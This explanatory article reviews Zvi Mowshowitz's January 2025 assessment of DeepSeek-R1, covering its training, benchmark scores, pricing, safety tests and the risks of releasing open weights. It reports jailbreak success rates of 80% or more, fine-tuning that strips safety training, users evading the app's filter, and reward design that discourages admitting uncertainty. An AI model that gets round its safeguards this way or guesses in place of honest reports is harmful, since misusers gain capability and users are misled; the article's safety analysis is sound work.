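# Zvi Mowshowitz's January 2025 assessment of DeepSeek-R1: ability, safety work and open weights

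## DeepSeek-R1 and Mowshowitz's verdict on its ability and price

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025), a newsletter article published the next day. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write out a long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek released it with open weights, so anyone could download the numerical parameters that make up the model, run it and alter it. The company grew out of a hedge fund and was small, with a reported 100 to 150 engineers according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, another newsletter article of the time.

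DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a model it had released in December 2024 that was already well known for its low reported training cost. V3's base model is a language model trained to predict text, but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at each step, which keeps it cheap to run. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek compared this base model with the strongest open rivals, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found V3 ahead on most tests, especially in mathematics and code.

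R1 made news because of the comparison with o1, the first reasoning model of this kind, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) had announced in September 2024. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought and kept most of its training method secret. The name "o1" covers several models: o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini from September, the finished o1 from December, and o1 pro, which uses far more computation on each question. People who said R1 had matched "o1" often meant o1-preview.

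Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, much of it very long surveys of AI news. He thinks that AI more capable than people could well lead to human extinction, but he also uses the models daily and reviews them as a customer. *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), which he published within days of the model's release, reflects both his worry about extinction and his interest as a user. The first of its four parts covers DeepSeek's technical paper. The second, by far the longest, covers what the model can do and what it costs, the third covers policy and existential risk, and the fourth is a short collection of jokes and odd outputs. In the second part, he quotes other people's reports at length, mostly from social media, and adds his agreement, his doubts or a test of his own. This lets him cover a lot quickly, but much of his evidence is single users' impressions, or scores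 on private tests that readers cannot check.

### How DeepSeek trained the model

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two large models and six smaller ones. DeepSeek made R1-Zero first, partly as an experiment, by training V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the trainers adjust it towards those that score well. In each prompt, DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. Two rules produced the score. The first checked the answer. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The second checked only that the reasoning sat between the right markers, so nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge because,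 over a long run of training, a model tends to find outputs that score well with such a judge without being good.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that turns scores into adjustments. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO grades each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers out of sixteen are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The adjustment then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. Because GRPO compares answers with the group's average, it doesn't need the second model, usually as large as the one in training, that the older standard method uses to estimate what an average answer would earn.

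During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, although the training did not reward length, and they began to include passages in which the model rechecked its own steps. DeepSeek's researchers printed one such passage, in which the model interrupts its work on an algebra problem to flag an "aha moment", and wrote about it with some wonder. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, arguing that base models learn from text full of examples of checking one's work and trying another approach, so training that rewards right answers naturally brings out these behaviors.

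Mowshowitz wrote that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with "pure self-evaluations", and that R1 evaluates itself during training, which he thought raised the possibility of self-improvement. This is wrong for R1-Zero, whose answers were checked by ordinary programs against known ones. It is closer to the truth for R1, because V3 judged some of the answers in a later stage of R1's training. The difference matters because training that relies on automatic checking works best in subjects where a program can check the answers, especially mathematics and code.

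R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and built R1 in four steps. First, it fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These were thousands of long, readable chains of thought, including R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had cleaned up. (Mowshowitz writes in his summary that DeepSeek skipped this step, which is true only of R1-Zero.) Second, DeepSeek applied the same reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for the proportion of the chain of thought that was in the right language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced accuracy but kept it to make the reasoning easier to read. Third, it had the partly trained model answer many problems several times each and kept only the correct answers, which produced about 600,000 worked examples. It added about 200,000 examples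 of other kinds, such as writing, factual questions and translation, and fine-tuned V3's base model afresh on the whole set. Fourth, it ran a last round of reinforcement learning on prompts of every kind, with rewards that included helpfulness and harmlessness.

Mowshowitz passed on a complaint from the commentator 1a3orn that the paper contained almost no information about the problems DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* provides some of this information. It reports 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, and explains that DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to check.

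The six smaller models came from distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek took existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason from scratch, using R1-Zero's kind of training. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, far fewer than the 72.6% solved by the distilled model of the same size, which had learned from R1's worked answers.

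### A notch below o1

Mowshowitz opened by judging R1 "still a notch below o1" in the quality of its output, and further below o1 pro and the o3 models that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. He also considered it so much cheaper that nobody could argue with the price. He most liked that users could read its chain of thought. DeepSeek rated R1 higher than he did, claiming performance comparable to the finished o1 on reasoning tasks. The table compares some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1* with o1's.

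| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

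DeepSeek's staff had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so they copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports instead of running the model themselves. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little, but o1's lead on SimpleQA is not small. Mowshowitz mentioned that several people thought o1 knew more about the world, and added that he had not yet met a case where this came up, although the SimpleQA result was in the paper he had just reviewed.

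He treats tables like this as an upper bound on what a model can do, and he prefers the odd private tests of hobbyists and academics, which no company is training for. The most systematic one he had was PlanBench, which tests planning. Kartik Valmeekam reported that R1 solved 96.6% of its Blocksworld problems, in which the model must plan how to restack blocks into a given arrangement, but only 39.8% of a version with the same logic and different words. The 57-point drop suggests that R1 owed much of its first score to familiar wording. Valmeekam judged the results similar to those of o1-preview, at about a twenty-first of the cost.

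The other scores were weaker evidence. A user called Xeophon reported that R1 averaged 67% on a private test, against 58% for o1-preview, which he had run only twice. The physicist Steve Hsu said R1 was the first model to get everything right on a set of simple questions. Håvard Ihle reported top marks for R1 on his WeirdML test but had not tried o1 on it. None of these reports included a score for the finished o1, the model in Mowshowitz's verdict, so for that comparison he had impressions. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator and a great admirer of DeepSeek, thought o1 "clearly substantially ahead", mainly in long back-and-forth work, where R1 tended to attribute its own earlier words to the user. The "notch" was therefore a judgement based on impressions, and a fairly restrained one given how excited most of the people he quoted were.

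R1 did badly when Mowshowitz tested it himself. He chose a puzzle in which three people each announce an integer, and whoever picks the smallest number that nobody else picked wins. If all three pick the same number, the winner is chosen at random. The task is to find the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Another user had reported that R1 solved this puzzle and that o1 pro failed it three times out of three. Mowshowitz read R1's reasoning and found that it made repeated mistakes, caught some of them, assumed for no reason that the probabilities decrease exponentially, briefly switched to Chinese, and gave a wrong answer. When he pointed out the mistake, it repeated the same steps and reached the same answer. Its third answer was not quite entirely wrong, but he thought it was a guess based on pattern matching.

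The exponential assumption is right. If the integers are positive, the equilibrium in which all three players use the same strategy is to pick 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth, and so on. Against two opponents who play this way, picking 1 wins when both go higher (probability 1/4) and wins a third of the three-way ties (1/12), for a total of 1/3. Picking 2 wins when both pick 1 (1/4) or both go above 2 (1/16), and wins a third of the three-way ties (1/48), which also totals 1/3. Every other number gives the same total, so no player can do better by switching. R1 had the right form of the answer but failed to confirm it. A commenter on the WordPress copy of *On DeepSeek’s r1* reported a similar attempt in which R1 found the answer early, could not verify it, looked for others, and gave the right one after 197 seconds. R1's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so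 a single failure is weak evidence about how often it fails, but the two accounts of its working agree well.

Mowshowitz advised reading R1's chain of thought and ignoring its output. Seeing the reasoning let him spot what the model had missed, write a better prompt, or develop a single idea himself. That is a real advantage, but it is separate from ability. Second Thoughts warned that the visible reasoning and a livelier style than o1's were probably making R1 look better than it was. The policy writer Dean Ball found it well short of o1 on the legal and policy questions he cared about. Second Thoughts also reported an early consensus that R1 was mostly weaker than o1, but the summary it quoted in support was Mowshowitz's own. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, gave a separate opinion, which Mowshowitz quoted in a follow-up post, *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*. Mollick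 called R1 really good but not generally better than o1 or Anthropic's Claude. Mowshowitz kept to his view as the excitement grew. In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* he called R1 by far the best model at its price and by far the best open one, and said that he was using it for a large share of his own questions.

On 31 January Mowshowitz reported a direct comparison with the finished o1. R1 had scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, against 20.5% for o1 at its low setting, which uses the least reasoning. His figures match those in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had published two days before, so the two reports count as a single measurement. The gap of under five points fits "a notch", and the two models reasoned at similar length, with R1 using about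 6,000 tokens per puzzle and o1 about 7,000. But ARC Prize had also run o1 at its medium and high settings, where it scored 31% and 35%, using about 22,000 tokens per puzzle at the high setting. For a customer who wanted the best answer at any price, the gap was more than a notch, because R1 scored less than half as much as o1 at its high setting.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI-1. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported scores of 0.3% for R1, 0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and an estimated 1% for o1 pro, all too close to zero to rank the models. The ARC-AGI-1 results support Mowshowitz on the direction of the gap between R1 and o1, but its size depends on how long o1 is allowed to reason.

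### What the two models cost

DeepSeek's models have remained slightly behind the leading ones and much cheaper. The programmer Simon Willison headed his 2026 note on the company's V4 models "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Mowshowitz usually gives price little weight when he compares models, but he made an exception for R1. A reasoning model gets better answers by writing more, so cheaper tokens let a customer buy more reasoning, which may make up for a somewhat weaker model.

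AI companies charge by the million tokens, with one price for input (what the user sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). Mowshowitz gave R1's prices as about $0.55 and $2.19. For o1 they were $15 and $60, as OpenAI's *o1* page confirms. For example, a question might have 1,000 tokens and the response 2,000, with 1,500 for reasoning and 500 for the final answer.

| | Input, 1,000 tokens | Output, 2,000 tokens | Total |
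|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $0.00055 | $0.00438 | about $0.0049 |
| o1 | $0.015 | $0.12 | $0.135 |

Both the input and output prices of o1 are roughly 27 times R1's, so o1 costs about 27 times as much for any mixture of input and output, as long as the two models write equally long responses. The "30 times cheaper" claim that circulated was this figure rounded up.

Mowshowitz accepted the ratio of 30 but cut it to about 10 because he thought R1's customers had to pay for reasoning tokens and o1's did not. He asked R1 what share of its output was reasoning, got an estimate of 60% to 80%, and scaled the advantage down to match. In the example, OpenAI would then charge for only 500 output tokens, which would lower o1's total to $0.045 and the ratio to about nine. But OpenAI does charge for o1's reasoning, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *On DeepSeek's r1*, quoting the line on OpenAI's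 pricing page that counts hidden reasoning tokens as output. Customers of both companies were paying for the chain of thought, though only DeepSeek's could read it. Mowshowitz's mistake had understated DeepSeek's price advantage, so the correction strengthens his verdict on price.

The cost of using a model, however, depends on how much it writes as well as its list price. On PlanBench, o1-preview cost 21 times as much as R1, close to what the list prices imply, while o1-mini cost a little less than twice as much. Claude Sonnet cost several times as much as R1 per token but only a fifth as much on the same test, presumably because it wrote so much less, though it also did badly.

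ARC Prize paid $0.06 per puzzle for R1 and $0.43 for o1 at the low setting, a ratio of only about seven. The two models wrote nearly the same amount, so length does not explain the ratio. Six cents for 6,000 tokens is about $10 per million, more than four times DeepSeek's own output price, while o1's bill matched OpenAI's list price. Most likely ARC Prize ran R1 on another company's machines. Such hosts charged more than DeepSeek did, and a user quoted in the WordPress copy of *On DeepSeek’s r1* gave the price at one of them, Fireworks, as $8 per million tokens. Mowshowitz said that he would not trust DeepSeek with anything he actively wanted to keep private. For customers who felt the same and rented R1 elsewhere, the saving over o1 was closer to sevenfold than thirtyfold.

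## What safety work DeepSeek had shown, and what tests found

When DeepSeek released R1, it had given the model some safety training, meant to make it refuse or avoid harmful outputs, but had published no tests of what harm the model could do or be made to do. Nobody outside the company could say whether it had run such tests privately. Mowshowitz's first post is about the training. He complained about plans and testing in two later posts, on 28 and 29 January.

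### What DeepSeek disclosed in the two versions of its paper

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* has a few sentences on safety. DeepSeek wrote that in the last round of reinforcement learning it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the chain of thought. R1 scored 63.7% on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0% for V3, and DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions. The results table covers about twenty tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and writing, but includes no safety tests.

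The revised version contains far more about safety. It dates from April 2025 at the earliest, because DeepSeek took some of its comparison scores from a public leaderboard that month. DeepSeek explains in it that, to train R1 for harmlessness, the company collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe according to fixed guidelines, and trained a second model on the labels. That model supplied the safety reward during R1's training. DeepSeek also added about ten pages of safety tests and a short ethics statement. In the statement, it concedes that jailbreaks (prompts written to get an answer the model was trained to refuse) can lead R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also concedes that anyone can weaken a public model's safety training by fine-tuning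 it.

The January paper therefore did not show how much safety work DeepSeek had done. The labelled responses must have existed before R1 was finished, but DeepSeek had not mentioned them. It is less clear when DeepSeek ran the published tests, but it ran at least the comparisons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after releasing R1, because that Anthropic model came out later.

### How Mowshowitz's charge developed

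AI assistants are often meant to be "helpful, honest and harmless". In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz noted that DeepSeek had trained for helpfulness and harmlessness but seemed to have "fully dropped honesty". He expected this to cause trouble but did not explain how. One problem is that rewarding correct answers can discourage honesty. The reward for mathematics problems treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing, and the training gives it no reason to report its uncertainty.

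Mowshowitz was right that DeepSeek left out honesty, and the revised paper does not fix this. DeepSeek describes reward models for helpfulness and safety but none for honesty. The closest thing to an honesty rule is in the filter around DeepSeek's own service, which is meant to catch a few kinds of fabrication, such as made-up private data or a claim to have phoned someone.

He also doubted that the helpfulness and harmlessness R1 had learned would carry over to unfamiliar situations, or last if models began to improve themselves. He thought the problem would get worse if trainers defined harm by fixed rules or graded each output on its own, without asking what sort of model the resulting adjustment would produce. The safety reward in the revised paper does both, applying predefined guidelines and judging each response separately. He also thought DeepSeek's method had no natural place for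 people to supervise the training without slowing it badly. His doubt about self-improvement rested partly on a mistaken belief that the model graded itself throughout, and no test discussed here is relevant to it. Jailbreak tests are relevant to his doubt about unfamiliar situations, because a jailbreak puts a familiar harmful request into a form that the safety training did not cover.

That first post contains little direct evidence of R1's behaviour. Users had got R1 to write, without a jailbreak, that humans are terrible and deserve to die. Mowshowitz pointed out that they had asked for such opinions. He thought it good, on the whole, that a model would supply them, though he found the results unsettling. He also quoted an exchange in which the writer Zack Davis asked whether anyone had a plan for keeping such models safe once humans were out of the training loop. In a reply that Mowshowitz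 laughed at, Teortaxes, the DeepSeek admirer, suggested rewarding the models for being very nice and conceded that this might be harder than he had made it sound.

On 28 January Mowshowitz turned his criticism to the company itself. DeepSeek says its goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and to release it openly. Mowshowitz asked how DeepSeek meant this to end well, and answered that as far as anyone could tell it had no plan. His evidence was thin. He relied on DeepSeek's silence and on two reports from outside the company. An OpenAI researcher, Stephen McAleer, had asked publicly whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers and had mostly received abuse from DeepSeek's fans. Another commentator said he had met a former DeepSeek intern who did not know what an "AI doomer" was.

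A day later, in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz reported what he called the first actively positive sign, "however small". DeepSeek had signed an AI safety commitment from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed research institute. He quoted a summary by a social-media user who had read the Chinese text. According to that summary, signatories promise to set up an internal structure for governing safety and to test their models. They also promise to research the safety of frontier AI, including the danger of losing control of it, and to share that research publicly. The commitment is not legally binding. Mowshowitz thought that refusing to sign would have been a very bad sign, that signing committed DeepSeek to little, and that even full compliance would fall far short of what was needed. He was most encouraged by the evidence that Chinese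 and Western companies could agree on something, since the text resembled the commitments companies had made at Seoul in 2024.

McAleer urged DeepSeek to go beyond a signature and write a preparedness framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. He offered to help.

### What outside testers found

Cisco, the network equipment company, ran one of the first outside tests at the end of January 2025. It tried jailbreaks with 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and R1 gave a harmful answer to all 50. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 94%.

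A mostly Chinese group published a larger test in March. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 questions in Chinese and English, following the categories of China's security standard for generative AI. GPT-4o and a Qwen model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked samples. The researchers left one of the five categories unscored because it needed specialist judges.

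R1 did badly even on direct requests, without a jailbreak. In English, between 54% and 69% of its answers were unsafe, depending on the category, compared with 9% to 21% for V3. In Chinese, the ranges were 15% to 28% for R1 and 5% to 14% for V3. Ying and colleagues put the average gap between the two languages at 21.7 points, but the models differed widely. R1's unsafe rate was about 40 points higher in English than in Chinese, while V3's was less than 4 points higher. Any effect of R1's training on its caution showed up mostly in English. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic study from April, also found R1 more vulnerable than V3.

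Some of these "unsafe" answers would trouble few readers outside China. The category for violations of "core socialist values" includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, but also subversion of the regime and separatism, so R1's rate there, 59.5% in English, partly reflects how freely it talks about politics. That doesn't explain its rates for commercial misconduct (69.0%) and infringement of people's rights (66.1%).

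With jailbreaks added, R1 gave unsafe answers 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. V3 did worse, at 95% to 100% in most categories. Ying and colleagues prefer the explanation that R1's visible chain of thought gives attackers something to exploit. That fits the results for direct requests and the poor results of QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, but it doesn't explain why V3, which shows no chain of thought, did worst under attack. R1 and V3 also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of making the reasoning visible.

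Not all Chinese models had high failure rates. Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of the jailbreak prompts on average. It was a hosted service, though, so a filter may partly explain the low rate.

### What DeepSeek found when it tested R1 itself

In the revised paper, DeepSeek first tested R1 on six public safety tests. On five of them R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. On HarmBench it scored 35.0% without DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek attributed much of this to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request. When DeepSeek judged only the final answer, without the chain of thought, the score rose to 58.0%, so much of the offending material was in the reasoning. Leaving out the chain of thought made almost no difference on the other tests.

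DeepSeek then wrote its own test, with 1,120 questions in total. It listed 28 types of harm in four groups (discrimination, crime, harm to people and unethical conduct), wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each type, and translated them into English, counting the questions in both languages. GPT-4o classed each answer as unsafe, safe (relevant, with suitable warnings) or refused. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe or refused, and the rest were safe.

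| Model | Unsafe, direct request | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, direct request | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
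| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

Every model without DeepSeek's filter became less safe under jailbreaks. R1 lost 61 points, while its rivals lost between 3 and 16. R1 was the only model in the table that refused less often with jailbreaks than without them.

The comparison with o1 and Claude is not quite fair to R1, because DeepSeek could reach those models only as hosted services, and their scores include whatever filters their makers run. The comparison with V3 is fairer, because V3 and R1 were built from the same base model and DeepSeek tested both without a filter. Under jailbreaks, V3's share of unsafe responses was less than half of R1's. Ying and colleagues found V3 worse than R1, most likely because the two groups used different jailbreaks, so how V3 behaves under attack is uncertain. For R1, Cisco, Ying's group and DeepSeek all found unsafe response rates of 80% or more under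 attack.

DeepSeek's ethics statement describes these results too favorably. It rates R1's own safety, without the filter, as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The two models were comparable on direct requests, where R1 gave 25.2% unsafe answers and GPT-4o 22.0%, and on a version of the test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. They were not comparable under jailbreaks, where R1 gave 85.9% unsafe answers and GPT-4o 30.4%.

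The results support Mowshowitz's doubt about unfamiliar situations. R1 had learned to handle most harmful questions when they were asked plainly, but it mostly failed when someone changed the wording around them. DeepSeek's tests are about offensive or illegal content, however, and none of their 28 types of harm covers Mowshowitz's larger fear, that models will escape human control. The commitment DeepSeek had signed does name loss of control as a subject for research.

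### The filter around DeepSeek's own service

R1's two rows in the table differ because of a service-side filter, a check that a company runs around its hosted model but that downloaded weights do not include. DeepSeek's filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If anything matches, the system sends the message and R1's answer to V3, along with eleven rules, and V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them. The system can then withdraw the answer.

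The filter worked better against jailbreaks, where 4.3% of answers were unsafe, than against plain requests, where 8.5% were. Jailbreak prompts are probably easier to spot, and the first of V3's eleven rules is to look out for manipulation. The filter also led to many refusals, with the filtered R1 refusing 27.3% of direct but sensitive questions, compared with 3.6% for Claude, which gave only slightly more unsafe answers. DeepSeek chose the keywords and the jailbreaks in this test, so the 4.3% is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against attackers who invent their own.

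Users had seen what looks like the same filter in January, when they asked DeepSeek's app about politics. *On DeepSeek's r1* collects examples in which R1 began to reason about Tiananmen Square or the Dalai Lama, sometimes gave a full answer, and then deleted it. The policy researcher Helen Toner concluded that the censorship came from a layer on top of the model. Kevin Xu, who had tested this a week earlier, reported that the model answered freely when he ran it on his own machine. Mowshowitz agreed that the heavier censorship came from the added layer, with some bias in the model itself. He thought this approach made sense for DeepSeek, since a model forced to believe something false about one subject is likely to go wrong on others. DeepSeek's description of the filter does not mention politics, but the second of its eleven rules requires answers to comply with local policies and laws,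 and withdrawing a finished answer matches what users saw.

R1 was probably more censored than Xu's test suggested. David Finsterwalder got many refusals from the 7, 8 and 70 billion parameter versions, though those are distilled models and not R1 itself. In the test by Ying and colleagues, R1 broke the "core socialist values" rules in 59.5% of its English answers and only 14.8% of its Chinese ones, so someone who asked only in English would have found it less guarded. Even in the app, the political filter was weak; Mowshowitz noted on 29 January that Reddit users had already found easy ways around it.

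DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter, but they don't have to, and a person who runs the downloaded model at home has no reason to build one. The 85.9% figure is the relevant one for those users.

### From V3.2 to V4.1

After the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek did not make a habit of reporting safety tests. Mowshowitz and the newsletter Transformer both noted that DeepSeek's paper on V3.2, released in December 2025, reported no safety testing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, runs to more than 50 pages but has no section on safety. Its evaluation chapters cover standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, as well as Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. DeepSeek estimates in the report that V4, a much more capable model than R1, trails the best closed models by three to six months.

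*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) lists three computer security tests, including CyberGym and ExploitGym, under the model's skills as an agent, alongside programming and general office tasks. The scores are useful to anyone worried about hacking because they measure what the model can do, but not whether it would refuse to do it for a criminal.

DeepSeek may do safety work that it doesn't publish. In January 2025 it had a large set of labelled safety data and, judging from the vanishing answers, a working filter, but it mentioned neither in its paper. It could also have tested V4 without publishing the results, so the evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek does not test its models.

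The reply is weaker as a defence of the practice. DeepSeek published the most important number months after users had downloaded the model, and they could not have guessed it from the first paper. A private test may help DeepSeek run its own service, where it can add a filter, but it doesn't help people who run V4 elsewhere. They have to find out for themselves how the model behaves without a filter.

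## What releasing the weights made permanent

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the release of R1's weights. DeepSeek can change the filter on its own service or retrain the model it hosts, but it can do nothing about the copies people have downloaded. He made the argument in the third part of *On DeepSeek's r1*, under the heading "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". It has four premises and a conclusion:

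1. A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety training, which leaves a model that does whatever its user asks.
3. Anyone with the weights can cheaply add new abilities.
4. Some people will use the result to do harm.
5. So only two things can protect everyone else. Either the model is not capable enough to do serious damage, or defenders have stronger models.

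The harms he listed include terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also spam and people telling a model to maximize profit whatever the consequences or, for fun, to take over the world. He doubted that stronger defenders would be enough to prevent such harms. They would need a lead over the attackers, the will to use it and the ability to keep it indefinitely, and even then attacking might be easier than defending.

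Mowshowitz did not think R1 was capable enough to cause a disaster that people couldn't handle. He guessed that it meaningfully raised the risk of a catastrophe, or of something very expensive, but that the world would probably muddle through. One reason was that OpenAI was about to release o3-mini and then o3, which would give attackers another route to the same abilities and defenders a better tool.

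Mowshowitz's larger claim is that if everybody could run an AI far more capable than R1 and better than people at most things, people would gradually lose control of money and decisions, even if nobody was malicious or wanted that outcome. A company that let its AI act freely would beat one that kept stopping to check, so its rivals would have to let their AIs act freely too. He argued that spreading power widely strengthens people only while they are the most capable actors. Companies that rent closed models would feel the same pressure to delegate, so open weights are not the source of the problem. But nobody can switch off copies of an open model all over the world, whereas a company can switch off a model it hosts, and a government can order it to. R1 was too weak for its release to test Mowshowitz's claim.

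### How permanent the release is

A determined person can keep R1 no matter what DeepSeek or any government decides. One user, Awni Hannun, ran a compressed version of the full model on two Apple desktop computers, and it produced text faster than he could read it. Another user priced each machine at $5,000, so the setup cost about $10,000.

A week later, Mowshowitz qualified his heading's claim that "nothing can fix this." In *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, he concluded that a government would have real options if it ever wanted to restrict a model that was already open. He quoted a commentator who argued that if hosting such a model were illegal, almost all individuals and all companies, research labs and providers of computing power would stop. Mowshowitz agreed that the effect would be large, because the law would make something easy annoying and risky. It would not stop people who badly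 wanted the model, or an AI capable enough to ignore the law. His original claim is therefore right about a committed terrorist group but too strong about casual misuse, which depends on the model being easy to get.

The premise about safety training also has good support. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a study by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues from the research organization FAR.AI, found that fine-tuning removed the safety training from both open and closed models. A closed model's developer can still screen customers' training data and close their accounts, but nobody can apply these controls to anyone who has downloaded the weights.

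### What "v3 implies r1" means, and what the step cost

Mowshowitz summarized his claim about adding abilities as "v3 implies r1." He argued that DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1 so cheaply that anyone who releases a good base model now in effect releases its reasoning version too, because somebody will soon make it. If he is right, a company that tests a base model, finds it harmless and publishes it still doesn't know whether the reasoning version will be harmless.

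DeepSeek had not disclosed what the step cost. Mowshowitz cited Claude's estimate of $2 million to $3 million in computation, which he called reasonable. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives a much lower figure.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
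| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. The total leaves out V3's training, earlier trials on a model with 30 billion parameters, and salaries. Mowshowitz's estimate also covered only computation, so the two are comparable, and his was seven to ten times too high. By DeepSeek's figures, the reasoning step cost about a twentieth of the $5.5 million usually quoted for the computation behind V3.

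The mistake helps his argument, because more people can afford a cheaper step. Someone repeating the work might pay even less, because R1-Zero accounted for more than two-thirds of the cost, and one of its uses was to supply early examples of reasoning, which anyone can now get from R1.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached the same conclusion separately in issue 397 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He pointed to the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used for distillation and argued that a set like that can turn almost any language model into a reasoning model. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which kept such examples scarce, but anyone could produce them once R1 was public, a change Clark called a "one-way ratchet".

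The base model has to be good, so "almost any" is too generous. Mowshowitz quoted a researcher who had tried similar reinforcement learning on language models since 2019, beginning with GPT-1 and GPT-2, and who thought DeepSeek had succeeded because base models had improved while the training method had stayed the same. DeepSeek's own results support this. R1-Zero's kind of training took V3's base model to 77.9% on the AIME (71.0% in the first version of DeepSeek's paper), but took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only to 47.0%. The step is also cheap but not easy, because it requires running 512 advanced chips and a model as large as V3. A company or a government could do that, but most individuals could not and would have to distill a smaller model instead.

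### Sky-T1 came before R1

On 31 January Mowshowitz gave Sky-T1 as an example of how cheap the smaller version had become. Sky-T1 is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote that the group had trained it with DeepSeek's techniques two weeks later, starting from QwQ-32B-Preview, for $450 and with only 17,000 examples.

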